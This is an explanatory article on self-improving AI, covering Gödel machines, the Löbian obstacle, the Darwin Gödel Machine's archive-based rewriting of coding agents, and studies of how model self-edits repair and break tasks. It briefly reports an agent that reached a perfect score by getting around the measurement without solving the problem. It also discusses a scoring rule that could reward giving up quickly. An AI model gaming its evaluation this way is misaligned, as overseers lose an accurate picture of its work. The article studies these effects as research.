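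$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "with this bit set as shown". At time $t_1$, the machine transfers control to the new program if the switch bit is 1 and keeps running its current software if the bit is 0. The theorem is therefore that switching at $t_1$ has a higher expected utility than not switching. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time.

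### Why carrying on includes every later rewrite

Carrying on means continuing to search for proofs, so its value includes whatever rewrites that search would find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. A new program, A, would earn 12 points an hour but would delete the proof searcher. Switching to A is worth 12,000 points, which is better than the 10,000 the machine would earn if it never changed. But if the present searcher would find a 15-point program, B, after 100 hours, then carrying on is worth

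$$100 \times 10 + 900 \times 15 = 14{,}500.$$

The target theorem for A is then false, and the machine keeps searching. If B were 900 hours away, continuing to search would earn only 10,500 points, less than switching to A. A version of A that kept the searcher and found B after the same 100 hours would earn 14,700, so switching to it would be better than waiting.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows directly. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine therefore cannot get stuck by taking a small gain that rules out a larger one it would otherwise have found. But "global" covers only what this searcher would find, judged by these axioms and this utility function, so the comparison leaves out any far better program that the searcher would never reach.

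A Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function, but not what the hardware controls, such as the clock. A new utility function must be better according to the old one, so the machine cannot simply redefine reward to make it easier to earn. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to an idealised self-improving program, but makes the axioms and the utility function read-only.

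The search for proofs ends when the machine's life ends, or earlier if the machine proves that it would do better without the searcher. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible.

### How many improvements can a machine prove?

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and there may be many. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer a non-trivial question about what a program computes correctly for every possible program. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem covers infinitely many cases, whereas a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events. The machine also needs to prove only which of two utilities is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than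 installing the faster version takes.

Schmidhuber adds that if no proof exists, humans "cannot do much either". This reply is weaker, because improvement doesn't require proof. Programmers regularly improve software by testing it, and the success-story algorithm improves a learner without proving anything.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that every acceptance rule based on sound proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. Suppose a program succeeds if it eventually stops and outputs 1. To show that a new program is better, the machine has to show that the old one fails. This may mean showing that the old program never stops, which can't be confirmed by running it, however long it runs. A computer can list all provable improvements by working through every possible proof, but no computer can list all true improvements. If only finitely many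 true improvements were unprovable, adding them to the list of provable ones would complete it, so infinitely many must be unprovable.

Tests have a related limit. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic rule that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any such rule, someone could write a program that applies the rule to its own code, then fails if the rule accepts it and succeeds if the rule rejects it. The Gödel machine avoids bad changes by rejecting some good ones, while the success-story algorithm accepts both and tries to undo the bad ones later.

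These proofs concern programs with no time limit. With a fixed limit and a finite number of candidates, a computer can run every candidate and check the result, which supports Schmidhuber's reply about limited lives. But a time limit can hide damage, as it does in a series of updates that Moser and colleagues construct. With ten tasks, the first program would solve all ten, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. After five updates, the score within the time limit has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

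Even when a useful proof exists, it may take too long to find. With 50 possible instructions, Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives a particular 20-instruction program a probability of $1/50^{20}$. Finding it could take about $10^{34}$ times as long as running it. At a trillion steps a second, that is hundreds of trillions of years for each step the program runs. The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a designer could start with a better one, such as a language model that writes proofs.

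### Proofs about an assumed world

A better proof searcher cannot correct false axioms. If the axioms include the false assumption that future users will bring the same kinds of task as those in a test suite, the machine could prove that it should delete code that those users need. The success-story algorithm would at least detect the fall in reward and restore the code. To restore it, a Gödel machine would have to find another proof, and its new software might no longer include a proof searcher.

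Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by putting it into the axioms, which can describe a range of possible environments. The proofs can then concern expected reward. But the designer still has to choose the range and the probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore argues that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

Proofs about code depend less on such assumptions. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) consider formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code. A coding agent could perhaps prove that a new search tool returns the same results as the old one in fewer steps. But to prove that a new prompt will solve more tasks, it would need axioms that predict how its foundation model responds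 to prompts. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs, and in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use statistical tests.

### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises even if all the axioms are true. Suppose a machine could replace itself with a faster version that also acts only on proofs. The machine cannot work out all the successor's decisions in advance, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be good because it will act only on what it has proved, and whatever it proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

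Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. Write $T$ for the system, $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the same claim expressed inside the system. Then

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

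If $T$ trusted itself about every statement, it would prove every statement, including $0=1$. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem for self-modifying AI, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. A machine that reasons this way cannot justify some obviously safe rewrites.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle prevents the Gödel machine both from showing that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy and from putting an upper limit on the value of continuing its search. Since the machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent, it cannot rule out that a later search will use a contradiction to "prove" that it should adopt some program, which happens to be the best one possible. It therefore cannot prove that switching now is strictly better than continuing, and this global comparison is what makes a switch so valuable.

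This argument does not apply to some rewrites. Schmidhuber describes a machine in a long set-up phase that could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. A program that starts pressing now will earn more than the machine could by switching later, even with the best luck, and it does no further reasoning that the machine would have to trust. The obstacle is more serious for a successor that will keep improving itself.

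Adding an axiom stating that the machine's proofs are reliable would make its reasoning inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent decides to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid this procrastination paradox.

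One partial solution gives each successor a weaker set of axioms, which its predecessor can prove reliable. But a machine that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each one can prove the next reliable for a limited class of statements. These include claims that a checkable condition will hold at every future time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world". An agent using this sequence can justify any number of rewrites, though Fallenstein and Soares could not extend their proof to Gödel machines.

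Other work changes the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) has each agent justify its successor by reasoning about which statements are assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the rules for knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem also fails for probabilistic reasoning.

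Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Armstrong's point in *Understanding Trust*, sketching proofs that certain agents maximising expected utility would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. Their most developed result allows a modification to change only one of the agent's responses. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The result further assumes that a modified agent does no better than an unmodified one that behaves the same way, so faster code brings no benefit. It therefore shows when an agent would leave its own decisions alone, whereas a Gödel machine needs to recognise when a rewrite would be an improvement.

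## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents rewrite copies of their own code. The system tests these changes instead of proving them worthwhile, and adds every copy that still works to an archive.

The team came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Sakana AI, a Japanese company. They ran the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. Most of these exercises require writing a single file from scratch.

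### From a failed task to a new agent

The first agent is deliberately simple. On SWE-bench it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and had two tools. One runs shell commands. The other displays and edits files, but can only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. Each iteration produces one child, in six steps:

1. Choose a parent. The archive holds only the starting agent at first.
2. Choose something to fix. On Polyglot this is always a random task that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, as He describes, it is sometimes a goal that the designers wrote, such as "solve empty patches" for agents that often submit no change at all.
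3. Diagnose the failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of its attempt, the change it submitted and the results of the hidden tests. It picks one improvement and writes it up as a feature request. Its instructions ask for something that would help with any project, not just the one in the log.
4. Rewrite the code. The parent receives the feature request as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code. It does not see the failed task.
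5. Test the child. It first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
6. Store the child. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

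The acceptance rule therefore depends on viability alone, so an edit that only improves an agent's logs would survive. The score still affects how often the child becomes a parent.

The diagnosing model receives the hidden tests, so it could pass on the answers through its feature request. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

Testing in stages saves a lot of money. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing all 80 children on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000 at the same price. The whole run cost about $22,000. But 60 tasks give only a rough score. An agent that can solve 45% of such tasks has about a one in four chance of missing the 40% mark. It would still enter the archive, but with a less precise score.

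### The weight of a parent

The system chooses parents at random, with a weight that depends on the agent's score $s$ and the number of working children $c$ it already has:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+c} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}.$$

The second factor is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for weak agents to near 1 for strong ones. It equals one half when the agent solves half its tasks. An agent with a score of 0.5 and four working children has a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One with a score of 0.3 and no working children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

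Suppose the archive contains these four agents. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 28% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 33% |
| C | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 38% |
| D | 20% | 9 | 0.005 | 1% |

A greedy search, which always builds on the best agent so far, would choose A every time. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses A a little over a quarter of the time, and even D could become a parent again. It excludes only agents with a perfect score, since they have no failures left to learn from.

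The curve separates weak agents much more sharply than strong ones. Raising the score from 20% to 30% multiplies the weight by 2.5, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by 3%. That suited an experiment that started at 20%. In an archive of agents that all score above 80%, the choice of parent would depend almost entirely on how many children each had, unless the owner moved the midpoint of the curve.

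Broken children do not count towards $c$, so an agent with ten broken children has the same weight as an agent with the same score and no children. The formula also does not account for how well the working children perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the later Huxley–Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by the performance of its descendants.

### What stayed fixed, and when the run ended

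An agent could change any of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not its foundation model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In the code released with *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the program that runs the outer loop is separate from the agent's main file. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the diagnosis step was also fixed, so agents could get better at carrying out feature requests but not at deciding what to request.

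Zhang and colleagues kept the outer loop fixed because changes to it would take too much computation to evaluate. The effect of a new tool shows up after one round of tests, but the effect of a new rule for choosing parents shows up only after many generations. They set no numerical limit on mutation size. The only restraint was the instruction to propose one improvement at a time, which could mean a few lines of code or a new component.

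The halting rule was a preset limit of 80 iterations, regardless of the scores. The run took about two weeks on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

### Results on two benchmarks

On SWE-bench, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. OpenHands, the best human-designed, open-source system whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, scored 51% on the same 200 tasks with the same foundation model. On the Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14% to 38%.

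Several changes behind the best SWE-bench agent affect how it handles files and failed attempts. One lets the agent display a chosen range of lines. Another swaps the command that overwrites a whole file for one that replaces a single passage, provided the passage occurs exactly once. A third checks the agent's answer before submission. If the answer is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, up to three attempts. Later changes have the agent produce several solutions and use a foundation model to choose among them.

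On the path to the best agent, the children at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A greedy search would not have built on these weaker agents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some weaker ancestors contributed features that led to large gains later.

The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same tests to guide the search and pick the best agent. The team also tested the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the system had not used. The score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 24 on the tasks used in the search. The team did no similar check on the rest of SWE-bench. The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and about three quarters come from one, the web framework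 Django.

The team repeated runs of the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. For SWE-bench, He found one run of each version in the released logs. *Hyperagents* provides some further support with a successor system, tested on the same Polyglot tasks and also for 80 iterations. Its median score across five runs rose from 14% to 34%.

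In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One agent earned a perfect score by getting around the measurement without solving the problem. According to Sakana AI, the team could spot this because the archive records every change.

### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions of the system to find out which parts of the design mattered. The greedy version always chose the best agent as the parent. In the version with a fixed editor, the starting agent wrote every change, so later agents could get better at solving tasks, but those improvements didn't help write the next edit. The version without an archive always built on the most recent working agent.

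| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy selection | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive also removes selection by score, so the last row doesn't show the effect of the archive alone. In that version, each new agent that works replaces the previous one, even if it is worse. Greedy selection, which always builds on the best agent, reaches 39.7%. So about 17 of the 27 points between the last row and the first can come from building on the best agent, and the remaining 10 are the estimated benefit of sometimes building on others.

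That estimate is uncertain. If both scores come from 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, before accounting for chance variation in a single run. The four versions rank in the same order on Polyglot, which makes it less likely that the full system won by chance, but its 8-point lead over greedy selection there is only four tasks out of 50.

The fixed editor did worse partly because more of its edits broke the agent. In the full system, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change. Over 80 iterations, that gave the full system about 41 working agents to choose from, against 26. The full system also cost more, $22,000 against about $10,000 with a fixed editor, because working agents go on to further tests. The version without an archive also cost about $10,000, so an owner could have run either of the cheaper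 versions twice for the price of the full system and kept the better result.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the system improves because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. The comparison with the fixed editor is consistent with this. The rise to 50% alone does not establish it, because He's simulation reached about the same score by selecting among edits whose average effect was zero.

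### A greedy system for comparison

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a greedy system developed at about the same time. It also keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always writes the next change, and it changes its own code. The agent first reads the archive to see what earlier versions did and how they scored, with no separate model to diagnose problems.

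"Best" includes speed and cost as well as the score $p$, which runs from 0 to 1. For a task that costs $d$ dollars and takes $t$ seconds, the utility is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{d}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

An agent that reaches the 300-second time limit is stopped and loses half its utility. Solving a task for $2 in two minutes scores 0.85. The weights can favour an agent that gives up quickly, because failing immediately at almost no cost scores nearly 0.5, about the same as solving the task for $10 just before the time limit. The published results show no shift towards giving up quickly, and the average cost per task stayed around $2.

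Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The thirteenth version scored 27%, down from 44% for the twelfth, but the fourteenth reached 53%. Greedy selection protects against a bad edit because the loop returns to the best earlier agent. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive lacks this protection.

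Robeyns and colleagues report that their agent depended too much on its early ideas. Later proposals were often variations on the first few, and a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often made later proposals worse. Building on a wider range of agents might help, but greedy selection may not be the only cause. The agent also read the record of earlier attempts before proposing a change, which could draw it back to the same ideas even with a different parent.

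The peak of 53% does not show that greedy search works better than the archive method. The agent started with more tools, including helper agents and an overseer that could interrupt it when it got stuck. Its time limit also held down the early scores, and much of the initial gain came from editing files faster. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The greedy version that Zhang and colleagues ran is a better comparison because it uses the same starting agent, diagnosing model and tasks as the full system.

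### Do the improvements carry over?

An edit might help only with the model or tasks used during the search. To test this, Zhang and colleagues put other foundation models into the initial and best agents, and ran the best agent from each benchmark on the other.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Foundation model in the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
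| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | not changed for the test | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | not changed for the test | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent's improvements transferred well. They helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than they helped the model used in the search, and they doubled the score on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in the search. The Polyglot agent, however, gained little more than one point with either Claude model, which is too little to support the claim that its improvements work across models. Its 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench could also be due to chance.

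In another test, the system evolved an agent mainly on Python exercises from Polyglot. That agent did about as well on the other languages as one evolved on all the languages. The results suggest that some improvements, such as better file editing, are useful in many settings, while others make up for the weaknesses of a particular model.

### Scores from 2025

Newer systems have since surpassed these scores. R&D World (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for its Mythos 5. Zhou, Hu and colleagues list GEA, a system that modifies agent code, at 71%.

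OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. All the leading models OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which means the models had seen this material in training.

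Such exposure makes a score a poor measure of a model's ability, but it does less harm to comparisons between a parent and a child that use the same frozen model. Both have access to whatever answers the model has memorized, so a difference between their scores has to come from the scaffold or from chance. The 2025 experiment is therefore still useful for comparing search methods. It is a weaker guide to how much a current agent could gain, since Zhang and colleagues note that newer models can manage with simpler scaffolds on these benchmarks. An agent that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most five percentage points, so repeating the experiment with a current model would require harder tasks.

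## What a language model's self-edits do: size, aim and damage

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise in score from 20% to 50% came from both 80 attempted edits and the selection among them, so it doesn't show what a typical edit did. To find out, He analysed the system's public logs, then ran experiments in which small language models revised their own instructions.

### Three measures of an edit

Directedness compares the failure that the editor saw with the parent's other failures. He adds two more measures. Spread is how far an edit favours failures similar to the one shown, such as those in the same programming language. Net score change is the number of failures repaired minus the number of correct results broken, as a share of all tasks. For an edit prompted by failure $e$, the three measures are

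$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(F \setminus e), \qquad c = \bar{Y}(F_c \setminus e) - \bar{Y}(F \setminus F_c), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{broken}}{N}.$$

Here $Y(e)$ is 1 if the child repairs $e$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{Y}$ is the share repaired in a group of failures. $F$ is the set of all the parent's failures, $F_c$ is the subset in the same category as $e$, and $N$ is the number of tasks.

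The hypothetical child with the line-editing tool had a directedness of 0.79. It repaired seven of its parent's 30 failures and broke four correct results, so its net score change was 3/50, or 6 percentage points. Suppose that ten of the 30 failures, including the one shown, involved very long files. If the child repaired four of the other nine long-file failures and two of the remaining 20 failures, its spread was the difference between those repair rates, 4/9 − 2/20, or about 0.34.

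Aim is hard to measure because some failures are easier to repair than others. If a system always showed its editor the easiest failures, the editor would seem well aimed even if it ignored them. Drawing the failure at random avoids this problem. If an edit takes no account of the failure shown, that failure is as likely as any other to be among those it repairs. A child that repairs six of its parent's 30 failures then has a 6 in 30 chance of repairing the one shown, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of shown failures an aimless editor would repair on average. The idea comes from Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück's 1943 test of whether bacteria mutate in response to the virus that threatens them.

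### Looking for aim in the logs

The logs that He analyzed cover six runs: the full system, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive, each on two benchmarks. In 145 usable edits, the system had picked one of the parent's failed tasks at random to show the editor, and the resulting child worked and attempted that task. Twelve of these edits repaired the task shown, while an aimless editor would be expected to repair 16.4. The repair rate was 8.3% for the tasks shown and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main statistic, an e-value, was 0.15, below the minimum of 20 required as evidence of aim.

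The test could have missed a small advantage. It had an 89% chance of detecting a true advantage of eight points, and a 72% chance for six points. The edits did not clearly help similar tasks more than others either. On Polyglot, they repaired other failures in the target's language 6.0 points more often than failures in other languages, but chance alone would have produced a difference of 5.4 points.

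The system's design partly explains this, because the edits are meant to be general improvements and the agent that writes the code isn't shown the failed task. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines. But if a general edit removes the cause of the failure that prompted it, it should still help more with that failure than with others, unless they all share that cause.

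A simplified version of He's mathematical model shows why low directedness can accompany a very useful edit. Suppose the parent's failures have $k$ equally common causes, and each edit completely removes the cause of the failure shown. It always repairs that failure, and repairs any other with probability $1/k$, so

$$\text{directedness} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{share of failures repaired} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

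When the failures have ten causes, the edits are highly directed, but each repairs only a tenth of the failures. Directedness falls to zero when there is only one cause, even though a single edit then repairs every failure.

### Progress from edits that average zero

A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain over 39 edits was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points and a standard error of about 1.2, so the true average could well be zero.

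Some of these repairs and breakages were noise, because the system tested each agent only once. In the version without an archive, scores varied from parent to child by only 3.3 points. Even if all of that variation was noise, the true effects of edits in the main run still varied by about $\sqrt{7.2^2 - 3.3^2} = 6.4$ points.

Selection can turn this variation into progress. If a parent has ten working children whose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of them will be about 1.54 × 6.4 = 9.9 points better than the parent on average. Three such steps would take an agent from 20% to about 50%. In practice each step would gain less, because noise sometimes makes a worse child score highest and fewer failures remain to repair as the score rises.

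He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times, drawing each edit's true effect from a distribution with a mean of zero. He took the spread of effects, the noise and the share of edits that left a working agent from the logs, and the rules for choosing parents from the system's code.

| Version | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
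| Fixed editor | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

Zhang and colleagues instead attributed the full system's lead over the fixed editor to compounding improvement. He found no sign that better agents wrote edits with larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

The self-editing agents did, however, produce working children more often, and on SWE-bench their advantage grew during the run. Their success rate rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second, while the fixed editor's fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% for the self-editing agents and 23% for the fixed editor. This supports part of the compounding account, since the self-editing agents remained able to edit their code as it changed, while the fixed editor became less able to. But this source of improvement is limited, because a success rate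 that starts at 43% can rise by a factor of at most 2.3 before it reaches 100%.

The simulation shows that selection among edits with no average benefit would have been enough to produce the observed scores, but not that this is what happened. Its inputs came from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, and its range of 37% to 65% for the full system is compatible with other mechanisms. It also takes the share of working children and the spread of effects as given, so it can't rule out that better editing improved either of them. The average edit may also have helped a little, though an average gain of more than about half a point would be hard to reconcile with the nearly flat run without an archive.

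### Can newer models foresee repairs and damage?

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar balance of repairs and damage in 18 runs with newer models. In each run, one language model edited the scaffold of a coding agent and named the failed tasks it expected each edit to repair. Only about one in ten of those tasks passed in the next run. On separate validation tasks, half of all changes in outcome did not reappear on a rerun. Counting only those that did, the edits repaired 148 tasks and broke 134.

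*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better aim from GPT-5.4 on a benchmark of 89 tasks. About 34% of the repairs the model predicted occurred, compared with 6.5% for random predictions. For predicted breakages, the figures were 12% and 5.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model can foresee the repairs its edits will make but little of the damage.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks. If the random predictions of repairs covered all 89 tasks, most were for tasks that the agent already solved and no edit could repair. Only about 23% to 30% of the tasks were failing, so random guesses among those would have been right 22% to 28% of the time. Limiting random predictions of breakages to tasks the agent already solved raises their chance rate only to 7% or 8%. With these corrections, both kinds of prediction beat chance, but by no more than about 60%.

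Self-edits can do more unforeseen damage than repair, even after selection. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports that two editing methods left the agent worse than it started in half of 24 tests, by up to about ten points. It suggests that lucky scores and undetected breakages may build up over successive edits.

One remedy is to test a draft on tasks that the agent already solves. The editing models in *VERSE* could try out a draft before submitting it. Those that could also revise their own tools and instructions included an already-solved task in 34 of 81 trials, while those with fixed instructions did so in 2 of 89. In 16 comparisons with the same methods without *VERSE*, the self-revising versions did better every time and the fixed versions did worse eight times. Each configuration was run only once, so these results don't establish that the extra checks caused the difference.

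### Sound and faulty instructions

Nobody knows what caused the failures in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, so an experiment by He used planted errors. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions called a playbook. It scored 79% with a sound three-line playbook and 53% with a faulty one that added three rules, such as rounding arithmetic answers to the nearest ten. The same model then saw one question it had failed, its response and the correct answer, and revised the playbook.

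| | Sound playbook | Faulty playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions tested | 27 | 28 |
| Shown failure repaired | 52% | 61% |
| Other failures repaired | 27% | 24% |
| Spread to the same category | +3.6 points | +21.1 points |
| Correct answers broken | 31% | 11% |
| Net score change | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

The revisions to both playbooks were directed, but only those to the faulty playbook clearly helped with similar questions. Removing its rounding rule could fix many arithmetic failures at once. The sound playbook had no such faulty rule to remove, and its revisions tended to warn against the reasoning trap in a single question.

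The sound playbook also had more to lose. If an agent solves a share $s$ of its tasks, and an edit repairs a share $p$ of its failures and breaks a share $b$ of its correct results, the net change is

$$\Delta = p(1-s) - bs.$$

Self-edits produce a net gain only if $p/b$ is greater than $s/(1-s)$, where $p$ is the repair rate, $b$ is the breakage rate and $s$ is the share of tasks the agent already solves. An agent that solves half its tasks benefits whenever the repair rate exceeds the breakage rate. If it solves 79%, the repair rate has to be almost four times the breakage rate, and if it solves 95%, 19 times. An editor with the same repair and breakage rates can therefore help a weak agent and harm a strong one.

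Much of the damage came from rewriting a single line, the instruction to keep reasoning short and put the answer in a fixed format. Revisions of the sound playbook that kept this line lost 4.9 points, while those that changed it lost 26.0. When He accepted other answer formats and let cut-off responses continue, the average loss fell from 19.0 points to 9.8, so about half of the original loss was due to answer format and cut-off responses.

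The editor could also misread a failure it was shown. One planted rule required counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In six of the 12 revisions prompted by such failures, the editor wrote that the model had not followed the rule, although it had. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two made the rule stricter.

### Limiting an edit to one part

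In a second study, He put the instruction about answer format where the editor could not change it, and measured the results on held-out questions. For Qwen3-4B, revising a sound playbook lowered the score by at most one point on average. The two studies differed in other ways, but this result supports the view that the format line had caused much of the earlier damage.

He also compared rewriting everything with editing only one part. For two small models, that part was a section of the playbook. For an agent that answered questions by writing short programs, it was usually one function in a code library. The results below average over sound and faulty starting points.

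| Agent | Correct answers broken, full rewrite | Correct answers broken, one part | Net change, full rewrite | Net change, one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with playbook | 6.4% | 5.9% | +1.3 points | +1.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini with playbook | 12.8% | 16.7% | +2.1 points | −0.4 points |
| Agent with code library | 0.3% | 4.7% | +4.4 points | +11.2 points |

A narrow scope was not always safer. Full rewrites of the code library broke very little because more than half of them reproduced the agent exactly. Narrow edits did change the agent, so they did more damage but also much more good. They had an unfair advantage, though, because the function to edit was chosen using knowledge of the correct code (He).

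When the model had to choose which section to edit, narrow edits gained 3.7 points for Qwen3-4B and full rewrites gained 1.2. For Phi-4-mini, narrow edits gained 0.5 points and full rewrites gained 2.4. The difference for Qwen3-4B disappeared over eight rounds of editing and selection. Both methods gained 13 to 15 points by removing a rounding rule planted in the starting playbook, but less than one point when the starting playbook was sound.

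The best scope also depends on what the other parts contain. Lin and colleagues put each of four parts from an evolved agent into the original agent on its own. The new memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3 and the new control code by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete evolved agent gained only 7.3. They found that several of the parts made the agent recheck its work, so together they wasted steps. The test had 89 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

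### When anything may change

A model that is free to edit anything may still make mostly one kind of edit. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, on 40 computer security tasks. Its agents could rewrite any part of their scaffold, but 72% of the new versions only wrapped existing tools in more code, which mostly added no new ability. The best agent solved 20% of the tasks, and all the agents together solved 25%.

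Fan and colleagues' own system divides the scaffold into four parts: strategy, rules for using the environment, output processing and a library of skills. The model considers each part in turn and can leave it unchanged. If an edit fails a basic check, the system undoes that edit and keeps the others. The system solved 37.5% of the tasks. It also evolved a separate set of agents for each task and diagnosed failures differently, so the restricted scope may explain only some of the difference.

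Gurkan and colleagues found similar repetition in their toy language. The model mostly reused a few templates and swapped details, such as "left" for "right", so it could keep producing new programs while exploring very few designs.

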